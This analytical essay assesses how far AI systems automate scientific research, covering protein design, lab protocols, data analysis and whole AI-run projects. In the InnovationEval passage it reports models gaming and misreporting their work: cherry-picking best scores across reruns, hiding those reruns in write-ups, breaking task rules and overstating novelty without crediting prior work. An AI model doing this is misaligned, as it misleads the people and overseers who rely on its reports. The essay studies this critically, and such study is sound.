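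Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

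Both sides may be right about the facts they can check. Anthropic could search the literature and find nothing, because the Copenhagen work wasn't in it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about such systems. An AI that checks its ideas against published papers will therefore sometimes call an idea new when specialists already know it.

For a forecast of what AI can do, whether Claude reached the finding without having seen it matters more than who was first. The microbiologists who tested Co-Scientist treated its match with their unpublished finding as a success because they believed the system couldn't have seen it. If Claude hadn't seen Mestre's work either, its match with that work is evidence of ability, even though his team has a strong claim to have come first. The match would mainly be evidence of memory if Claude had learned from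 the team's conversations. Outsiders can't check whether it did without access to the training data.

People also disagree about how much of the work Claude did. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, in its announcement, credited its scientists with only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which people directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

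Some biologists object to the word "discovery." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, describes a widely shared post which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what this cluster does and hasn't shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the report for Anthropic, called the finding intriguing and worth investigating. On that view, Claude has produced a good hypothesis, and its value depends on experiments that people still have to do.

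### Direction and order

The forecast predicts the direction of change in literature review well. Systems that search and summarise papers have gone from inventing references to supplying the background for laboratory experiments. In the earlier calculation on AstaBench, a model's general score predicted its literature score better than it predicted the model's score in any other category.

For hypotheses, the evidence for the forecast's direction is good only when ideas are judged on paper rather than carried out. Gottweis and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, came close to Co-Scientist's ratings with much less computing time. This suggests that a better general model can replace some of Co-Scientist's elaborate system of agents and tournaments. But an AI judge again gave the ratings. Si and colleagues did have ideas carried out, but the ideas came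 from only one model, so their results can't show a trend.

The forecast that literature review would be automated before hypothesis generation is hard to confirm. In 2024, expert readers rated OpenScholar's answers above those written by experts, but expert readers also rated research ideas from AI models of about the same age above human ideas. Hypothesis generation falls behind only when people carry out the ideas. Literature reviews rarely face an equally demanding test, in which someone relies on an AI's review for a real decision and later finds out what it missed. These studies therefore don't prove that literature review came first, though it probably did, because its errors are easier to find and correct.

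The main obstacle to a better test of hypotheses is time, not money. Si and colleagues gave each researcher three months to finish, and by the time the reviews arrived, an AI company might well have released a successor to the model being tested. The company could easily afford to repeat the study for every major model. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a bonus of $600 and their reviewers $50 a review, or about $120,000 in total before computing costs.

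## Testing the forecast on experiments

AI's results vary widely within every step of research. A forecast based only on the step would miss this variation. It would predict that AI designs and analyses experiments about equally well at a computer and at a laboratory bench, and falls behind only where somebody has to handle the materials.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic used its own past research to test how well its models choose experiments. It collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude Code, its programming agent, on open-ended problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments in these sessions when the researcher took what proved to be a detour. A model read the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher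 had the better idea. The judge chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't show that the models choose better than researchers in general. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher chooses badly at a fraction *p* of all decisions, and both rates apply to Mythos Preview. The model then has the better idea in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of cases. A laboratory would gain by always following the model only if this share exceeded one half, which requires *p* to be above 0.68.

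The judge's hindsight distorts both figures. At the 129 bad moments, the judge knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere, while the model's step was untested and only had to sound promising, so the 64% is probably too high. At the 127 strong moments, the judge knew that the researcher's step had worked, so the 20% is probably too low. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may favour proposals that resemble its own.

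The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same cases. With only 129 cases, though, the margin of error on the 13-point gain is about 12 points if we treat the two results as independent. The models have probably improved, but the test is too small to show how quickly. A better test would carry out both steps and compare the results, as Kanke did with proposed experiments in *rTaste*.

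### Protocols on paper

*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a July 2026 test of Biomni, an AI agent for biology. Researchers asked it to plan a gene-editing experiment that would insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Biomni chose the sequence, worked out how to join the fragments, planned how to grow the bacteria and proposed a way to check the insertion. Yuanhao Qu, a co-founder of the company behind Biomni, said it had done the whole process, but Biomni did none of the lab work.

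Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge, objects that such protocols look complete but are often unreliable. He compares them to a soufflé recipe, because an inexperienced cook can follow every line and still end up with a flat soufflé. On this view, the written steps leave out much of what makes an experiment work, and a reader who scores the protocol on paper may not notice what is missing.

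*A Research Agent for All Biology*, the paper describing Biomni, reports ten tests in which experts rated the system's written plans for copying DNA at about 4.5 out of 5, level with plans by human experts and above those by trainees. A DNA synthesis laboratory followed one of the plans and obtained the right sequence, but this single success doesn't show how often the other plans would have worked.

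Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, compared appearance with performance on a larger scale. They had 13 AI systems turn biological procedures into programs for a liquid-handling robot, on 294 tasks. They scored the quality of each program and separately checked whether it could run, which required valid code, quantities that matched the procedure, and volumes and containers the robot could handle. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 77 and 86 for quality, but no more than 35% of any such model's programs passed the checks.

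This supports King's warning, although these programs failed before any physical lab work began. The study also shows that people can write down much of the missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues' own system, ProtoPilot, uses a library of practical rules from experts and checks and revises its code as it works, and it passed 96.6% of the time. A forecaster who knew only the general models' scores would have badly underestimated what a laboratory could do with a better scaffold.

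Some beginners have also succeeded with AI protocols, which is hard to reconcile with the soufflé comparison. *CRISPR-GPT* presents an agent that plans gene-editing experiments and reports its use to disable four genes. Roberts, in *CRISPR-GPT Turns Novice Scientists into Gene Editing Experts*, describes its use by people new to the technique. Part of the system learned from scientists' discussions in an open forum, which tend to include practical details that published papers omit. But this kind of gene editing is well documented, and there would be fewer such discussions of an unusual experiment.

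Scientists often adapt an existing protocol to their own cells or equipment instead of writing a new one. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) builds 149 test questions from changes that scientists made to published protocols. It scores answers on whether they deal with the consequences of a change for later steps, such as a larger volume that no longer fits the next container. This scoring is closer to King's concern than a rating of how complete a protocol looks.

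### Proteins designed by general models

The largest laboratory tests of AI designs concern binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, so finding a binder is often an early step in developing a drug. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Three months earlier, Anthropic had instead tested Claude by having it run the specialist design programs that protein engineers already use.

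| | Anthropic, August 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the general model did | Chose and ran specialist programs, then ranked the results | Designed the proteins' shapes itself |
| What specialist models did | Generated shapes and sequences, predicted binding | Supplied sequences and selected candidates |
| Designs tested | 1,320 | 322 |
| Designs that bound | 354 (27%) | 35 (11%) |
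| Targets with at least one binder | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

OpenAI's 11% is within the 10 to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical for such projects. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model. The number of successes also varied by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, lists 18 binders for one target and a single binder for another. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the loops that antibody fragments use to grip their target, and 70% of the new versions bound. That task is easier because it starts from a protein that already works.

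The general model's success rate was modest, but for the forecast it matters more that the model produced working shapes at all. Protein design used to require models built for the purpose, and a general model has now acquired part of the skill. It is unclear how much the general model contributed to the 11% success rate, since specialist models wrote the sequences and decided which designs went to the laboratory. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to be stable, safe and specific to that target, and OpenAI has not yet tested the designs for these properties.

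Anthropic's result shows how far a general model can get with specialist tools and good instructions. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a prompt of about 16,000 words that sets out how an expert runs a binder design project. Once Claude had the prompt, nobody took part in any design decision. Two independent laboratories made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them. For the target RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

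The same project gives only weak evidence that a more capable model designs better proteins. When each model worked on all its targets at once, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs bound their targets, compared with 22.6% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. With 390 usable designs from each model, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time, with a budget of $10,000 for each instead of $50,000 for 14. The set of targets was slightly different, but changing the working method and budget seems to have mattered at least as much as changing the model.

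A forecast based on general capability would have picked the wrong model for one difficult target, TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 designed several binders for TNFα, while Mythos Preview designed none. Anthropic doesn't know why the generally more capable model failed.

### Running experiments at a computer

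The fastest progress on record is in running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to speed up that program as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

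Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup is 13 times the 4-fold speedup a person achieves in a working day. This doesn't make it 13 times as good as the person, who might find much more with a month to work on the problem. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Anthropic warns against treating 52 as the gain a company would see in real training, where engineers have already removed much of the inefficiency. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same program.

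This test suits AI unusually well because its feedback is fast, exact and easy to get. Claude changes the program, runs it and sees how many seconds it took. If each trial takes five minutes, Claude can run 96 in eight hours, while the biologist with the heat-sensitive yeast waits two or three days for one set of colonies. Claude doesn't need to understand why a change helped, since it can keep whatever lowers the time and discard the rest. The correctness checks catch many changes that would speed up the program by breaking it.

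An agent can use fast feedback to correct mistakes during the task, and developers can use it beforehand to train models on similar problems, as they can with any task that is easy to grade. The test doesn't show how much of the rise from 3 to 52 came from such training.

### Running experiments at a bench

Robots can now carry out some AI-written protocols. Jiang and colleagues gave ProtoPilot, an AI system, requests in ordinary language and ran the programs it wrote on laboratory equipment. In the simplest experiment, the robot started bacterial cultures in 96 small wells, and all 96 grew. In a harder one, ProtoPilot planned 16 altered versions of two genes for light-producing proteins, and sequencing confirmed 15 of them.

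ProtoPilot also dealt with failures. In one experiment, colonies grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty, and the other plates were too overgrown to pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot attributed this to a spoiled antibiotic and too much liquid on the plates. It wrote a new protocol with fresh antibiotic and a smaller volume, and the second attempt worked. Because it changed both at once, we can't tell which diagnosis was right, though that may not matter to a laboratory that only needs the colonies. The experiments were standard procedures with results that are easy to read from a plate or a DNA sequence, and ProtoPilot's developers chose them.

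A robot can do only what people have equipped it to do. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a robotic biologist with a catalogue of 13 operations, built from routines for tasks such as pipetting and removing lids. A better language model can combine these operations in new ways, but it can't add new ones to the catalogue. LabOS, which 张 also describes, leaves the handling to people. Its AI agents watch a scientist at the bench through smart glasses and raise an alarm when something departs from the plan. The scientist stays in control, so LabOS assists with the work rather than automating it.

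Laboratories where robots run experiments and software chooses the next ones are often called self-driving. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports on a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan the products with X-rays, day and night. The lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem. People also decide what the lab should look for. It is therefore at about level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, the same level as the training run that stays stopped until its engineer wakes up.

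The A-Lab also shows that fast experiments don't guarantee reliable results. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The robots had made the samples quickly, but identifying them took longer and needed people.

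OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had the better-defined goal of making a protein more cheaply when they connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The reactions took place in a liquid extract of cells. Because the protein glows, an instrument could measure the yield directly. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 designed each batch of reactions, software checked that the laboratory could run them, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the data to plan the next batch. After six rounds over two months, which tested more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, the cost was about 40% lower than a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, according to Scientific American.

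Each round took about ten days on average, far longer than a run of the training program, but it returned results on about 6,000 mixtures. Robots can make up for slow feedback by running many experiments in parallel. This works for small reactions in plastic plates but is harder to do with clinical trials or fields of wheat.

GPT-5 had help in achieving the saving. R&D World reports that the biggest improvement came when the team gave it access to the internet and to a preprint from Jewett's laboratory describing the benchmark to beat. Meanwhile, Ginkgo's scientists improved the DNA and the cell extract. Jewett called GPT-5's recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped. The experiment shows that the cycle works, but not how much of the saving came from GPT-5's designs.

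### From data to conclusions

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question, analyses the data, reads papers and writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested its accuracy on 102 statements from three of its reports. Experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had used. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

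| Type of statement | Accurate | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 8 | 14.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 5 | 17.9% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 8 | 42.1% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 21 | 20.6% |

Kosmos was almost three times as likely to be wrong when it interpreted results as when it reported them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with only 19 interpretations, Kosmos's true accuracy at interpreting results could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

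The gap may also be weaker evidence of poor judgement by Kosmos than it seems. An interpretation that combines one result with one claim from the literature fails if either is wrong. If errors occur independently, both will be right only 0.855 × 0.821 = 70% of the time. Even perfect reasoning from those inputs would often lead to a wrong conclusion, and 70% is well within the margin of error of the measured 58%. Improving the analysis and the reading might therefore make interpretations more accurate without any improvement in judgement. Mitchener and colleagues also didn't run the same check on papers by human scientists, whose interpretations would surely contain errors too.

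In one of Kosmos's own studies, a correct analysis led to an interpretation that went too far. The system received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which researchers had cooled, and had to explain why cooling protects the brain. Its estimates of the largest changes matched the human team's almost exactly. Like the human team, it concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, but it also ruled out that the brain was making more of them from scratch. Ruling that out requires measuring how fast the chemicals turn into one another, and the data showed only how much of each was present at one moment.

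Kosmos can also miss something obvious to the owner of the data. Philine Guckelberger, a geneticist at Stanford, gave it a table with 30 million rows, and it ignored the column that separated two kinds of DNA region. After she pointed this out, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

AI does better when the analysis is routine and the answer is checkable. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to confirm what a compound is and how pure it is. Claude finished both analyses within 23 minutes and measured a purity of 96.4%, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. One file was in an undocumented format, which Claude decoded and then confirmed it had read correctly by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. In the other analysis, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared after a chemical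 test, then checked its work and found that only two had. This was a single routine sample, but it shows that AI can correct its own errors before anyone relies on the result when the task includes a way to check them.

### Does feedback explain the pattern?

These results suggest that progress depends less on the research step than on how quickly, cheaply and clearly someone can find out whether an attempt worked. Zitnik (2026) makes a similar comparison between fields in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and the search for better programs, checking a candidate costs almost nothing, so AI can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Anthropic also notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be verified fairly quickly.

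If feedback matters more than the research step, tasks within the same step should differ according to their feedback. The table pairs two tasks from each step.

| Step | Task | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Protein binders | Weeks in a laboratory, but a useful computer score much sooner | 27% bound; 10–15% is typical |
| Design | Next step in an investigation | Nobody sees what the rejected step would have shown | About 20% preferred over a researcher's strong move |
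| Execution | Speeding up a training program | A time in seconds after every trial | 52 times as fast |
| Execution | New materials in the A-Lab | Fast, but experts disputed what the data showed | A correction to the 2023 paper |
| Analysis | Routine chemical data | Agreement with the instrument's own totals | Matched the laboratory |
| Analysis | Interpreting data and literature | No direct check | 58% accurate |

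In each pair, AI did better at the task with the clearer feedback. Protein design is the most instructive case, because AI did well even though the laboratory test takes weeks. Programs that predict how two proteins fit together scored each design, so Claude could improve a design many times before having it tested. The score was only a substitute for the laboratory test, but it was informative. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all its designs. Research with slow experiments may therefore become easier to automate when someone builds a good enough predictor of the results.

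Six tasks chosen after the fact can't prove the explanation, and several results don't fit it. Claude had the same tools and the same kind of score for every protein target, but its success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible protein whose smooth surface gives a binder little to attach to. Feedback can't explain this difference, because every target had the same feedback. Some problems are harder, or further from anything in the published record, than others.

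The cloning experiments pose the opposite problem for the forecast. ProtoPilot got 15 of 16 altered genes right, even though it takes days to find out whether one is correct. Biologists have been writing down how to do this for decades, so an AI can learn from other people's feedback without getting much of its own. Tasks with clear feedback also tend to have long written records, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains AI's success.

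Programs for laboratory robots partly separate the effect of fast checking from that of published material. Software can check such a program almost at once, but far less has been published about programming these machines than about cloning, and general-purpose models mostly failed at it. ProtoPilot used both repeated checks and rules from experts, and it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which helped more, but it does show that the existence of a fast check isn't enough. The AI must also have access to the check and be able to respond to the results.

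The researchers in the next-step test were working at computers, where a run can show within minutes whether a fix worked, but not whether a different line of inquiry would have been quicker. Computer research therefore gives people fast feedback on the steps they take and hardly any on their choice of steps. This distinction is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the explanation could become impossible to refute. If forecasters call feedback "clear" whenever AI succeeds and "unclear" whenever it fails, their explanation will fit every result without predicting any. They have to rate a task's feedback before they see the result.

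An experiment could test the explanation more directly by giving one model the training-speed problem several times, with the same program and total working time, and changing only the feedback. The model would see the running time immediately in one version, after an hour in another, and with random errors in a third. If feedback drives progress, the speedup should shrink sharply in the last two versions. If the model still sped the program up about 50 times, its skill would have to come mainly from what it already knew, and slow feedback would be less of an obstacle to automating the laboratory sciences than the present evidence suggests.

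## Testing the forecast on whole research projects

An AI that does each step of research well when people supply good inputs can still fail at a whole project, where later steps build on the AI's own earlier work. If a laboratory has to repair the result, the AI has assisted with the project but not automated it.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a project has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If one wrong step ruins the result and the errors are independent, the AI completes the project correctly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a project with 50 steps, the probability is about 8%.

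Researchers usually do better than this because they check their work and redo what went wrong. Let s be the chance of getting a step right and c the share of errors that a check catches. If the AI repeats a step until the check finds nothing wrong, and the check never rejects good work, the step ends up right with probability

s / (1 − (1 − s)c)

The table gives the chance of completing all ten steps correctly when s is 95%.

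| Share of errors the check catches | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Half | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% |
| All | 98% | 100% |

Catching errors matters much more than retrying many times. When the check catches half the errors, unlimited retries raise the success rate by less than a percentage point over a single retry. With unlimited retries, every project ends in a finished paper, but 23% of the papers contain an error that the check missed.

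Retries also help less than the table suggests if the AI lacks a skill and makes the same mistake each time. One weak step can then make the whole project likely to fail. Suppose an AI succeeds 99% of the time on nine steps but only 20% of the time on the tenth, which is to judge whether an odd result is real. Its average is 91%, and ten steps at 91% would give a 39% chance of success, but the true chance is 18%. A forecast based on average performance across research tasks will therefore overestimate success on whole projects whenever the tasks differ much in difficulty.

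### Projects with a score to improve

AI has had its clearest success on a whole project at Anthropic. In April 2026, the company gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored their methods on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

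Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long, so the result doesn't show that they were better hour for hour. That might not matter to a company, since each agent hour cost less than $25. More seriously, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents only had to find ways to raise the score.

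Epoch AI set a harder task in InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

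On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an already strong baseline. That figure compares the methods after equal numbers of training steps, which favors GPT-5.6 Sol's method because its steps took much longer than those of ordinary training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that GPT-5.6 Sol had access to.

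Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. This is weaker evidence about what the best models could do than it appears, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

Both models also reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Repeating a run is good practice if the researcher reports the average, but reporting only the best score makes chance variation look like progress. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method is useless. The models' reasoning records show that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely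 to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them.

The write-ups were also misleading about novelty. They described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Most individual statements were true, so a reader would have needed the training records to see what was wrong.

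Epoch AI then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. Its final submission presented another change as the main novelty, but that change contributed little to the score. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. No model matched the original result, even when it had the paper's text or had probably seen the paper in training.

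Agents did very well on Anthropic's problem and very badly on Epoch AI's, although both problems had a score to improve. A difference in the human work used for comparison probably explains part of this gap. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had worked for a week, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a method good enough to publish. Choosing a published method also hides the failures of human researchers, who rarely write papers about techniques that didn't work. Many capable researchers would fail to invent something as good as SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. InnovationEval shows that the models fell short of a human success, but not how they compare with a typical human attempt.

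Jaffe and Sherburn made a more even comparison in TasteVal, where people and models worked on the same eight problems under the same limits. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code so that programming skill could not affect the outcome. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem, and the best expert attempt was the standard. The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

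This result suggests that AI has some research judgement. But TasteVal's problems are fixed and quickly scored, so they are more like single steps than an open-ended project.

### Projects that other researchers judge

Most research has no agreed score, so developers have also submitted AI-written papers to the reviewers who judge human ones. In 2025, the developers of The AI Scientist, which searches for ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference on language technology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer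 the reviewers.

These papers show that AI can sometimes produce work that experts in the field will accept, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that acceptance is a poor measure of research ability. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected. Producing a paper with AI is also cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will be accepted. The AI Scientist's developers did disclose all three submissions, but we can't infer much from one success in three about how often the system does good research.

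Kirgis and colleagues tried to get a firmer judgement with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked one of the paper's authors to review the agent's work as a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewer had already spent months on the question.

The test used research questions from two papers. The first was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each trait by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' records. The detector should raise an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time, internet access and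 $3,000 to spend on the AI model.

The agents did the engineering themselves, repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments, and they produced complete papers. People intervened only to patch the agents' scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but both rejected the finished papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality received a 2 and the paper on the detector a 1.

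The agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. The one working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It then studied a few traits, chosen with little justification. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to any of them, though it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

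An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In terms of the earlier calculation, the check caught important errors, but the retries repeated the same approach. The check may also be less useful than it looks, because both papers were bad and an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdict.

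Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, which did not happen. These AI researchers were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering ability, but most correctly expected the agents to take scientific shortcuts.

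Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. If agents succeeded at half of all such projects, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The original researchers also had months and much more GPU time. Extra time would probably not have saved these projects, since the agents stopped exploring early and left resources unused. But a skilled person might also struggle to write a conference paper in six days.

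The choice of judges and questions also matters, because the people who ran the study had a stake in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. The paper states that some of the core team consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. The team recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews, which makes it easier for others to check the team's reading of the results.

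The researchers also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, to see whether their setup had caused the earlier problems. The new agent made better use of real data but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It had the opposite budgeting problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final paper.

### Epoch AI's own work

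Epoch AI has tested AI on less ambitious projects from its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

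Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so an average score of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time, and it would have to meet each one 93% of the time to complete half of such tasks. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model's average score could rise from 65% to 80% with almost no change in the number of tasks that a laboratory can hand over, and how that number could then climb quickly as the average approaches 100%.

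Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. The newer models that Hong tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have not changed the conclusion about the remaining tasks.

### What counted as success

The apparent conflict between these results is smaller once we compare what each project had to achieve.

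| Project | Who chose the question | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety problem | People | Share of a measured performance gap recovered | 97%; two researchers recovered about 23% |
| InnovationEval | People | Share of a published method's gain | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol; none for Claude Fable 5 |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a given area | A score from blind reviewers above a workshop's threshold | 1 of 3 papers |
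| Shadow evaluations | People | A rating from authors who had studied the same question | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | People | All the requirements for an employee's work | 65% of requirements met on average; no task fully acceptable |

AI did best when it could make many attempts, measure each with a reliable score, and compete against people who had spent little time on the task. Its results were worst when an expert assessed whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The AI Scientist's success is compatible with this, because a workshop reviewer has a few hours and doesn't usually rerun the experiments.

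The forecast has been right about the direction of progress so far. Agents now carry out the engineering of a research project over several days, and Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have. But the papers are worse than a forecaster would have expected from how well the same models write code and review literature.

### General weaknesses and research weaknesses

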